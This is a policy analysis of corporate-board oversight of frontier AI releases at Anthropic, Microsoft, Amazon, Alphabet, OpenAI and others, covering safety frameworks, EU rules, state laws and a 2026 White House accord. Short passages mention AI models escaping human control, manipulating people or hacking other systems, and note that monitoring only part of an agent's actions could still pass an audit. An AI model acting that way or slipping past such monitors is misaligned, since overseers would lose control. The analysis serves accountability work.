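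Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, explained one advantage of being a PBC in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders, because he offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a PBC can weigh the public interest against the price. This substantially protects a company that fears its technology could fall into the wrong hands, and Class F makes an unwanted takeover harder still.

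Gadinis was less confident about safety, where he thought the trust could hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point, according to Head Topics. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. She wondered whether competition, including from less restricted Chinese models, would lead the American companies to rethink their own restrictions.

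These doubts are fair, because the share structure does not set how cautious directors must be. It protects directors who want to release a model the public would consider reckless as much as those who want to delay one. The *Los Angeles Times* column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) makes a related complaint, that public shareholders would have "zero voice" and would have to trust the seven founders to do right by humanity. This is close to the truth for investors but slightly overstates the founders' power, since they do not choose the trust's three directors.

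The founders also have money at stake, unlike the trustees. Each holds between 241 and 246 million Class A shares, including some stock options, according to Financial Express. At the offer price, that is about $20 billion each. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would leave each with around $4 billion. People with that much money may care more about the mission than about another billion, and the founders left OpenAI partly over how to develop AI safely. But if the trust was meant to give the final say to people with no financial interest, it is strange to let the founders veto the director most likely to have that final say.

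Mowshowitz criticized the trustees themselves, calling the trust a good-governance body that does not look like an AI safety body. His description largely fits the current trustees, who know about public health, foreign policy, law, economics and physics. None is best known for technical research on AI safety, as Christiano was. They may be excellent at choosing sensible directors, but they are less able to notice when Anthropic's own experts accept a wrong safety argument, which is when the company would most need them to intervene.

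Anthropic has long said that its structure would prevent a crisis like OpenAI's. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that when investors and customers asked Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there, he told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought a repeat was possible, although she supported the experiment.

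Israel has the better argument about whether the board would act, since the trust cannot dismiss anyone and the founders will probably have screened the deciding director. Hadfield's concern applies to what would follow if the board did act. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. If directors removed the chief executive over a release, they would have to reassure the suppliers and lenders behind those contracts within days, while the founders asked the staff to overrule the trust.

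## Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet: oversight by general board committees

Microsoft, Amazon and Google DeepMind (Alphabet's AI laboratory) have frontier safety frameworks that leave decisions about releasing dangerous models to executives and internal review groups. None of the frameworks requires staff to bring such a model to the directors or gives directors a vote on its release. At Microsoft and Alphabet, the board committees that oversee AI also deal with subjects such as antitrust, litigation and compliance.

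Any of the three boards could still use its general authority to hold back a model, but someone would first have to tell the directors why they should, and the frameworks leave that to management.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026, with the same name as one of OpenAI's documents) mentions the board only in stating that the framework is subject to the company's normal corporate governance procedures, "including independent internal audit and board oversight". Microsoft does not specify which directors oversee the framework, what information they get, or whether they get it before a release.

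The framework describes the work of staff in far more detail. They first run benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, at several points between initial training and deployment. If the results suggest that a model may be dangerous, they assess whether it could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a destructive cyberattack, and how much it can do without human help. They rate each risk low, medium, high or critical. If a rating is high or critical, stronger protections must bring it down to medium or low before release. Microsoft also tracks loss of human control and harmful manipulation, but it is still working out how to test for them and how much risk to accept.

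Staff then send the results, with a recommendation, to the executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme. Staff must argue that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh it, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The executive officers "(or their delegates)" make the final decision. They must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do, which is useful because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

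The decision starts with executive officers, who are among a company's most senior managers, but Microsoft sets no limit on how far down they can delegate it.

Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, while Amazon promises only not to deploy. Although a pause in development would be a serious matter for any board, Microsoft's framework does not require anyone to tell the directors about one or consult them before lifting it. The framework also does not mention directors having a role in changing it. The chief responsible AI officer reviews changes before Microsoft adopts them, whereas Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy. Microsoft's changelog for the February 2026 revision lists new risks and a new testing schedule, but no new role for the board.

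Internal audit may turn out to be the more useful of the two. Internal auditors check whether the company follows its own procedures, and in a listed company they usually report to the board's audit committee. They could discover that a team had skipped an assessment or that a delegate had approved a model without the required evidence. But they would probably discover this only after the release, and few auditors could tell whether a test for biological weapons was a good one. Carmine Di Sibio, who used to head the accounting firm EY and is suited to this kind of work, joined Microsoft's board and its Audit Committee in May (Microsoft, 2026).

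Responsible AI itself appears to belong to a different committee, the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, as does digital safety. Microsoft lists both with compliance matters in antitrust, trade and national security. The committee also oversees environmental sustainability and corporate social responsibility, and works with management to review policies, programmes and performance in those areas. All of these are large subjects for a company of Microsoft's size. According to Microsoft's *Board Committees*, a list from before December 2025, only independent directors sit on the board's committees, and Penny Pritzker, a former US commerce secretary, chairs this one. Her background suits trade and public policy well but is less help in judging whether engineers have tested a model properly.

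Microsoft names AI among the subjects of one of its board committees, which investors have asked Alphabet to do. But Microsoft's framework does not require staff to send that committee a model's test results, even if they have rated the model critical. The committee could therefore discuss responsible AI regularly and still not learn of a particular release until it is public.

The framework may also leave out some models that Microsoft sells. Microsoft describes it as governing the frontier models that the company develops itself. It also applies to an outside developer's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. An OpenAI model that Microsoft sold unchanged would therefore seem to fall outside the framework. The Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies ran together, previously reviewed such models. OpenAI's Safety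 and Security Committee may have more say over an unchanged model than any of Microsoft's own directors.

### Amazon

Amazon does not mention its board in the governance section of its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*. The nearest provision is about a report to executives. If tests show that a model exceeds one of Amazon's thresholds, the testing team must report to "the SVP for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer, and legal counsel". (An SVP is a senior vice-president.)

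Amazon's three thresholds are high, so the report should be rare. A model crosses the first if it could guide a non-expert to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It crosses the second if it would let a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new security flaws and automate attacks on them. It crosses the third if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of AI that poses severe risks. A model that falls just short of a threshold goes through the normal launch review without a report.

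After the report, Amazon's "senior leadership" reviews the plan for protecting the model and must approve the protections before deployment. It also reviews tests of those protections as part of a "go/no-go decision". If the protections are not good enough, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has better ones.

This is a fairly clear right to approve, but it belongs to managers. Amazon does not define "senior leadership", which could mean the chief executive and the heads of the main divisions, or little more than the senior vice-president who received the report. That person is in charge of building the model and presumably wants to launch it. Sending the report to the security chief and the lawyers as well is a sensible precaution, because they are not responsible for building the model, but the framework does not give either of them a veto.

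Amazon's framework does not entitle any director or board committee to the report. Amazon could easily add a director to the list of recipients. Because the thresholds are so high, the board would hear only about the most dangerous models, and it would hear before launch. The framework is part of a company-wide responsible AI programme that is meant to show whether teams are following the framework. Directors could ask for the programme's findings, but they would have to know enough to ask.

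In its safety framework, Amazon promises to publish information about safety evaluations in a frontier model's documentation when it launches the model. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a set of answers to an international questionnaire, the company said it uses the same thresholds to classify the risks of its Nova models. The safety framework therefore entitles customers, but not directors, to some information about a new model's tests. Directors can surely get the results by asking, but the difference shows that Amazon wrote the safety framework for outsiders.

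Amazon revisits its framework at least once a year but does not specify who approves changes. The framework covers only models that Amazon develops, so it would not apply to the Anthropic models that Amazon sells to its cloud customers.

### Who approves a model at Google

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) never mentions the board, but two of its phrases could include directors. A model that has reached one of the framework's danger levels can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review new versions of the framework. These provisions are from version 3.1, dated 17 April, which was still the latest on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page in July.

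The second phrase is more likely to involve Alphabet's board, because "corporate governance" normally refers to a company's board and its committees. The directors may well see each new version, but they would not have to approve it. Google could also use the phrase for an internal committee of managers.

The first phrase matters more for releases. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and sets earlier "alert thresholds" to warn that a model is approaching one. Once a model reaches a critical level, staff develop protections and write a safety case, a checkable argument that those protections have made the severe risks acceptable. The governance function then decides whether it agrees. It must also agree before Google's own employees use the model for high-risk work such as automating AI research. Google DeepMind can keep developing the model without that decision.

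Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework was the first to describe Google DeepMind's governance structure, in a single paragraph. It states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalation, but it does not list the responsibilities or who holds them. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update overall but called this section "thin" and objected that the framework still relied on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The criticism is fair, because a reader cannot tell whether an escalated problem ends up with a vice-president, Alphabet chief executive Sundar Pichai, or the board.

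Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) states that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". This forum is probably the governance function in most cases, but Google does not list its members or their ranks. The Responsibility and Safety Council separately evaluates the laboratory's research, projects and collaborations. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page names the council's co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice-president. Both are managers at the laboratory, well below the parent company's board.

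A third group that Google describes, the AGI Futures Council, does include Alphabet directors, alongside members of Google's senior management. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The council makes recommendations to Google's senior management and Alphabet's board on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including technical safety and security, scientific projects, international standards and how to spread the benefits. It only advises, and Google distinguishes it from the groups that review launches. It could still make the board more effective, by preparing directors to ask better questions when a difficult release comes up. Google does not say which directors belong to it.

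Google did not mention a director or a board committee in the progress report's account of the Gemini 3 launch in late 2025. It credited outside testers by name, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Google described the model as its most thoroughly tested and published a report on why it considered the model safe to deploy.

Google DeepMind may consider what other public models can do when it judges whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. This marginal-risk argument deserves a board's attention. Anthropic sometimes needs the consent of its board and trust to use it, but at Google the usual governance function can accept it alone. Microsoft's staff may also consider how much a model adds to tools that people can already get, without asking a director.

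If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with governments where that would help. No equivalent rule covers Alphabet's directors, though management would presumably tell them before it told a government.

### Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee

A listed company describes its board in a proxy statement, which it sends to shareholders before they vote at the annual meeting. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists ten directors, seven of them independent. The other three are Pichai and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The board met eight times in 2025 and has five standing committees.

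| Committee | Members | Meetings in 2025 | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Roger Ferguson (chair), Marty Chávez, Robin Washington | 13 | Accounts, auditors, financial risk, reliability of infrastructure |
| Risk and Compliance | Ferguson (chair), Chávez, Washington | 1 | Legal, policy, reputational and operational risk; compliance |
| Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation | Washington (chair), John Doerr, Ram Shriram | 5 | Pay, succession, workplace |
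| Nominating and Corporate Governance | John Hennessy (chair), Frances Arnold | 4 | Choice of directors, succession, the board's own performance |
| Executive | Page (chair), Brin, Pichai | 0 | Certain high-level business and strategic matters |

Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee is the natural board committee to deal with a dangerous model. The board created it in October 2025, so its single meeting that year is not a sign of neglect. Its charter, reproduced on Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* page, requires it to meet at least four times a year.

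The charter does not mention AI. Alphabet's board explained in the proxy statement that the Risk and Compliance Committee helps it oversee the company's main risks, "including those related to AI, as needed". But under the charter, the committee is not responsible for risks that the full board or another committee oversees directly, and Alphabet's board says the full board already oversees the risks of developing and deploying AI. Together, these statements could mean that the committee has no role in overseeing a dangerous model unless the board asks it to help. The board may clearly understand who does what, but a manager could not learn from the charter whom to warn.

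The committee has considerable power to investigate once it takes an interest in something. It has full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees, and it can hire its own experts at the company's expense without asking management. Managers in charge of risk and compliance may contact it at any time. If that includes safety managers at Google DeepMind, they could take a concern about a launch directly to three independent directors. Formally, this is better access than many boards would have.

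The committee has little power to act alone on what it finds. It can approve changes to the company's code of conduct and recommend that the board appoint executives for risk or compliance, but it has no right to approve or delay a model. If its three members wanted to stop a launch, they would have to go to the full board and win three more votes, assuming all ten directors attended. The seven independent directors could stop a launch over the objections of Pichai and both founders, with one vote to spare, though the founders' extra voting power at shareholder meetings might make some independent directors hesitate.

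All three members have other duties at Alphabet because they also make up its Audit Committee. According to the *Audit Committee* charter, they oversee the accounts, tax planning, currency exposures, dividends and share repurchases. Washington also chairs the compensation committee. Her committees and the full board met 27 times in total in 2025, although some of those meetings may have been short or on the same day. She also works full-time as president and chief operating and financial officer of the software company Salesforce.

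The three are well qualified to oversee financial and legal risk, but none is known mainly for work on AI. Ferguson was vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve and ran the financial company TIAA. Chávez, a former chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, has the most relevant scientific training, with a master's degree in computer science and a doctorate in medical information sciences. He also sits on the board of the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre.

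The two best-qualified scientists among Alphabet's independent directors are on the nominating committee instead. Hennessy, who chairs the board, is a computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Arnold won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, and her laboratory uses AI to help design enzymes. She is probably as well placed as any company director to question a claim that a model could not help someone make a biological weapon. All directors may attend committee meetings, so she and Hennessy could attend when a model was on the agenda, provided they knew about it.

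### Should AI have its own committee?

Alphabet's board defended this arrangement in 2026 when it opposed a shareholder proposal on its oversight of AI. It argued that AI is fundamental to the company's operations and affects many kinds of risk, from privacy and competition to child welfare. It said that the whole board regularly discusses AI strategy and that broad committee charters let directors respond as risks change. It also argued that its members' expertise made changes to the charters unnecessary.

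There are good reasons to leave AI oversight with a general board committee. A model that can find security flaws creates risks for the public, Google's cloud customers and Google's relations with governments, and directors who see only the technical tests could miss much of that. A separate AI committee might also give the other directors an excuse to stop thinking about the subject. And the full board has powers that a committee of specialists would lack. It can replace the chief executive, and its compensation committee, which sets performance goals for senior managers, could give them a financial reason to take safety seriously.

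These companies may also find it easier than OpenAI or Anthropic to delay a model. Alphabet sells advertising and cloud services, Microsoft sells software, and Amazon runs a huge retail business, so a delay of a few weeks would be inconvenient but would hardly threaten any of them. Directors who held a model back would probably not face a revolt like the one OpenAI's board faced in 2023. This advantage is shrinking, though, as the companies build AI into more of their products.

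In a 2024 shareholder resolution, published in Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024), investors complained that it was unclear how Alphabet's board weighed its AI Principles against its financial goals. They asked the board to write AI into the charter of what was then the Audit and Compliance Committee. The board has since given risk and compliance their own committee, but without adding AI to the charter. SHARE (2026), a Canadian organisation that works with investors, wants formal oversight that would ensure "timely escalation when risks arise". It also objected that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the old committee's responsibilities in October 2025. Alphabet answers that the full board is responsible for the human rights risks of AI, which may be true but is harder to check than a responsibility written into a charter.

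SHARE cites lawsuits as its examples. In 2026 Alphabet agreed to a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant had recorded private conversations, and it settled cases alleging that chatbots had harmed minors. A committee that watches legal and reputational risk will notice such cases because they reach it through the company's lawyers. But if a model could help someone make a weapon, which is the kind of danger that frontier safety frameworks cover, there might be no lawsuit, complaint or bad press until somebody used it. A general risk committee is therefore better suited to overseeing the harms that AI products already cause than rarer, much larger harms.

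Quarterly committee meetings can also come too late to affect a launch. For example, a Google model could reach the critical level for cyberattacks a week after the Risk and Compliance Committee meets. Staff would add protections and write a safety case. The Launch Review forum could accept it, partly because a competitor has a similar model on the market, and Google could release the model a month later. The committee would meet again two months after the release and hear about the model in a summary of the quarter's main risks. Everyone would have followed the framework and the charter, but Arnold would have had no chance to spot a mistake in the safety case before the release unless management chose to consult her or the full board happened to discuss the launch.

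A dedicated AI committee would not necessarily solve this. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's safety and risk committee sees a model before release. Microsoft appears to have explicitly assigned responsible AI to a board committee, but under its framework no information goes to that committee. Directors most need a rule that certain test results must go to them before the company can proceed. Magic's rule that its board be notified immediately comes close.

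Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet could each add such a rule in a sentence or two. At Microsoft it could apply to any model that staff first rate high or critical, and at Google to any model that reaches a critical level. The boards would not need new committees, and directors would not have to read about every minor update. A board that also wanted the power to stop a launch quickly could delegate that power to the committee that receives the notice. The rule is meant for cases where an executive has persuaded himself that a dangerous model is safe and so sees nothing to report. Most executives would probably tell the directors about a model they knew was dangerous, even without the rule.

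Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee could improve oversight without changing any document. Its charter already allows it to ask Google DeepMind for every safety case before launch, invite Arnold and Hennessy to discuss it, and pay an outside specialist to look for flaws. It is not known whether the committee has done any of this, and Alphabet does not publish the committee's minutes.

### Meta and xAI

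There is less to report about the other two companies, Meta and xAI. The closest known provision to a board role in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is a centralised review process involving "senior decision-makers". This most naturally means executives, since a leadership team approved releases under Meta's earlier policy, so it is not evidence that the board takes part. xAI has a Risk Management Framework, which METR included in its comparison of twelve companies' policies, but it is uncertain whether xAI's directors have any role under it.

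## What laws and the White House accord ask of boards

None of the main AI safety laws clearly requires a developer to let its board decide whether to release a model. California and New York require large developers to describe how they govern themselves, and the European Union's code of practice encourages developers to give oversight to a board committee. The White House accord of September 2026 goes further because every company that signed it promised to have an independent board committee, but nobody can enforce the promise.

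Requiring a developer to have a safety committee is very different from requiring it to describe its governance or to get the committee's agreement before a launch. Suppose an outside auditor finds, a week before a launch, that a model's protections against cyber misuse fail too often. If the developer must only have a committee, the directors on it read the report and record their concerns, but the launch can still go ahead. If the developer must only describe its governance, it can comply by truthfully saying that it has no such committee. The launch has to wait only if the committee must agree to it.

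American law on financial audits sets stronger requirements for boards than any of the AI rules do. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's audit committee hires the outside auditor of its accounts, sets the auditor's pay and oversees the work. The auditor reports directly to the committee, whose members must be independent, so managers cannot choose a friendlier firm.

| Instrument | Must there be a board committee? | Must the company describe its governance? | Must directors agree to a release? | Who can enforce it? |
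|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Encouraged, but other bodies can oversee | Yes, to the EU's AI Office | No | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, publicly | No | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Yes, publicly | No | State attorney general |
| White House accord | Yes | No | No | Nobody |

### The European code of practice

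The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to the public. The code of practice gives a detailed way to do this. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out its safety and security chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, and companies may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

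Signatories commit to clearly dividing responsibility for systemic risk among the levels of the company, giving enough resources to the people responsible, and promoting a healthy risk culture. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on this chapter, has a heading for each commitment.

The code divides the responsibility into four jobs. Oversight means supervising the company's whole process for assessing and reducing systemic risk. Ownership means managing the risks, and it belongs to executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research. Support and monitoring means helping and checking on those executives, and it should go to an executive who does not also run research or products, such as a chief risk officer. Assurance means telling the overseers whether the process is good enough, which a head of internal audit could do with help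 from outside auditors.

Oversight can belong to the "management body in its supervisory function" (a European term for the directors who supervise a company rather than run it) or to another suitable independent body, such as a council. Under the code, a large company meets this part of the commitment if it assigns oversight to a specific committee of directors, such as a risk or audit committee, or to such an independent body. Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee would probably qualify, as would OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Anthropic might even be able to name its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

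A committee could satisfy the code by meeting four times a year to review how staff assess risk, without voting on any model or hearing about a particular launch beforehand. The commitment on resources may help directors more than it seems to, because it requires management bodies to oversee whether the people responsible for systemic risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A director could then ask, for example, why the safety team had waited three weeks for the computers it needed to test a model.

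The rule separating monitoring from research is also stricter than some companies' usual practice. At OpenAI, the safety teams now report to a vice-president in charge of both research and safety. If she were also responsible for monitoring systemic risk, this would not fit the code's recommended structure. OpenAI may have given that job to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer, but its public framework does not say who holds it.

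The code probably also explains the vague paragraph on responsibilities in Google DeepMind's framework, which closely follows the code's wording but does not name the people or bodies responsible. Google may have given the AI Office those details.

### What the AI Office can see

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can see much more than the public. Signatories must give it their full safety framework, including how they have allocated responsibility, within five business days of confirming it. They must also send it a report on each covered model, normally by the time the model goes on the European market. The report must justify accepting the model's remaining risks and describe how the company decided to proceed. Companies publish summaries of these documents only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The office should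 therefore be able to learn whether directors took part in a launch decision, even when outsiders cannot.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can request information, seek access to models and pursue recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. It could presumably ask for minutes or briefing papers to check whether the overseers had supervised anything. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

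These powers make the European rules an outside lever, but they work through the regulator rather than the board. The Commission could restrict a dangerous model even if the directors had approved of it. Punishing a company just because a properly informed board judged poorly would be harder, since the code does not specify how boards should decide.

### OpenAI Ireland's board

Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, exercises systemic risk oversight "for EU purposes". The subsidiary provides the group's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the code. A different company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with California's law.

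This makes legal sense. If the Irish company breaks European law, the Commission will hold it responsible, so its directors should know how the group manages risk. But the parent's staff in California design, train and test the models.

Suppose management in San Francisco decided to release a new model worldwide, but the Irish directors thought its protections against cyberattacks were inadequate. The directors could refuse to let their company offer it in the EU. They owe their duties to their own company and are not supposed to obey the parent blindly, so they would have good grounds to refuse if they thought the release unlawful. Management would then have to persuade them or delay the European launch, and even a month's delay would keep the model out of a large market.

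The directors could not stop the launch in the United States or have the model retrained. They probably couldn't pause an internal test either, because the model would not yet be on the European market. Their refusal would only partly protect Europeans, since an attacker in another country could use the model against a European hospital. To stop the model everywhere, they would need to convince OpenAI's management, the SSC or the Foundation's board.

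The parent could also replace the Irish directors. Under Irish company law, shareholders can remove a director by majority vote, and OpenAI presumably controls all the shares in its Irish subsidiary. It might also be able to make another group company the European provider. But it would hesitate to dismiss directors for insisting on compliance with European law, because the AI Office would want to know why. The Irish board's independence therefore depends largely on the AI Office.

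OpenAI does not name these directors in the framework or require any of them to be independent of management. Irish companies must register their directors, so anyone can look up the names. Large groups often fill subsidiary boards with their own lawyers and finance managers. If OpenAI has done so, employees would be overseeing their bosses' decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the code's idea of an independent body.

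The Irish directors see material updates to the framework, but the framework does not set out what they receive before a release. It does not entitle them to a model's test results or say that they approve its launch. It relies on Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for release decisions, and that appendix does not mention the Irish board.

That appendix also doesn't match the European framework's scope. The Preparedness Framework covers only disasters with thousands of victims or comparable economic damage, whereas the Frontier Governance Framework includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If a model might help kill a hundred people but not thousands, OpenAI promises not to deploy it while the remaining risk is unacceptable, but outsiders cannot be sure that the appendix's chain of decisions applies.

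OpenAI calls its published framework a summary of the fuller one it maintains for the EU. The fuller version may give the Irish board better information or a clearer role in decisions. If it doesn't, the AI Office could reasonably ask how directors can oversee a model's risks when they aren't required to see its test results.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, the "internal governance practices" that ensure they carry out their safety processes. They must also explain how they review a model's risks and protections when deciding whether to deploy the model or use it extensively inside the company. The act does not require a safety committee.

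A developer can meet this duty with very little detail. In its section on risk responsibility, OpenAI describes its internal governance practices as managing risk throughout a model's life and conducting ongoing legal and compliance reviews. A reader cannot tell from this who can stop a launch, though the appendix that the section refers to is clearer.

The law may discourage companies from promising their boards a stronger role. California can penalise a developer for not following its own framework, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance. A developer whose framework requires three independent directors to approve every major release could break the law by skipping that approval once, while a developer that promises only "compliance reviews" runs almost no such risk. Careful lawyers will prefer the vaguer wording, even at a company whose directors do approve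 releases.

Disclosure still has some use. Investors and journalists can compare companies' descriptions and ask why one is so much vaguer than another. Once a company publishes a firm promise, California can hold the company to it, but the state gives companies no incentive to give directors power in the first place.

SB 53 does mention directors in its rules on whistleblowers. A large developer must provide an anonymous channel where employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report serious dangers or violations of the law. The developer must share these reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the developer doesn't have to share it with that person.

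This is the most useful provision for boards in SB 53, because it gives directors information that management did not choose to send them. An engineer who believes her managers have hidden a bad test result can get her warning to the board without knowing any directors. Anthropic's policy already required quarterly reports to its board on alleged breaches, but directors at other companies may have had no such right. However, three months between reports is long enough for a company to release a model and start testing its successor. The law also does not require directors to act on a report, although Delaware's duty of oversight may make it risky to ignore one.

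State officials have a firmer right than directors to information about models that a company uses internally. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. It is odd that the law does not require them to send the same summaries to the board, though management probably would.

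New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version would have required each developer to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, most naturally read as managers. The state then amended the law to bring it close to California's, so it now requires developers, as California does, to publish a framework that covers internal governance. Developers must also report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the law doesn't require them to tell their own directors. Neither state's law requires a board committee or gives directors a vote.

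Neither law requires an independent audit. In California, a developer must describe how it uses outside assessors and, when it releases a model, report how far they were involved. The developer could truthfully report that an outside firm had tested the model and still not publish the firm's full findings or show them to the board.

According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Illinois adds safety audits to the transparency plans and incident reports that other states require. It is uncertain whether the Illinois law, SB 315, names boards, what internal governance developers must disclose under it, or whether an auditor's findings must reach the directors or the public.

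Those details will largely determine how useful the audits are to a board. If the auditor reports only to the managers who hired it, directors may get a reassuring summary of a worrying report. Directors who receive the report itself can ask about the findings before a launch, provided the audit is done by then. Publishing the report would help outsiders, though it might tempt the auditor to soften its findings or the company to limit what the auditor may examine. An audit could inform both groups if directors received the full report and the public received a fair summary.

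Crowell & Moring reported that California also created a process for validating AI auditors in October 2026. The process could stop a company from hiring an auditor with no relevant skill, but it does not by itself give the board a right to choose the auditor or see its report.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended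 the meeting but did not sign.

The companies agreed to four layers of controls. They will monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will check them again. Each company will also designate an independent committee of its board "to oversee and receive reports from" the internal teams and the auditors. The committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems they find.

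Directors would benefit from the right to these reports. Safety staff and an outside auditor would have a known group of directors to report to, which Google's published framework does not provide. Alphabet could meet the promise by assigning this role to its Risk and Compliance Committee and adding AI to the committee's charter. OpenAI has the SSC and Anthropic has a safety and risk committee, so they may not need new committees. Meta's framework gives directors no clear role, so Meta may need to make a bigger change to meet its promise.

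The accord does not define "independent", so a major customer or an old friend of the chief executive might qualify. It also does not specify which board the committee belongs to. Pichai signed for Google, whose parent is Alphabet, and the SSC is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not of the board of the company that sells the models. A committee of the parent's board would have much more authority than one at a subsidiary, as the example of OpenAI Ireland suggests.

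The committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, but the accord does not require any repair before launch. A company could release the model, put the fault on a list and tell the directors at the next meeting that engineers were working on it. A company that took the duty seriously would let the committee delay the model until the repair was finished, because a committee can hardly ensure anything if managers are free to ignore it.

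The audit also assesses only whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If it monitors only a tenth of what its agents do, and the monitor works perfectly on that tenth, the auditor could honestly give it a clean report. Directors would need to ask whether the control itself was adequate. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document sets no single testing method and creates no common government-appointed auditor. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards.

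That may be difficult legally. Crowell & Moring warned that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. An agreement on how to test a monitor is probably fairly safe. A common rule about when a board committee must delay a release would be far more useful to directors, but it would also look more like competitors agreeing to hold back their products.

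None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or its committee's decisions. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research provides for public reports, so in this respect a private contract gives outsiders more than the accord does.

### Enforcement and the December deadlines

Trump said, "I think it's morally binding" when asked whether the accord was binding. The signatories accepted no penalties, and though they wrote that "it may make sense" to turn the commitments into law over time, they did not promise to support any bill. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" (Common Dreams, *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*, 2026). Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment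 on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Warren is right that a company could break the promise without breaking a law written to enforce it. But the accord still goes further on boards than California or New York law, because neither state requires a safety committee. An independent director can also cite the public promise when she asks why she hasn't received the auditor's report. This is useful, but it helps most at companies whose managers already intend to cooperate.

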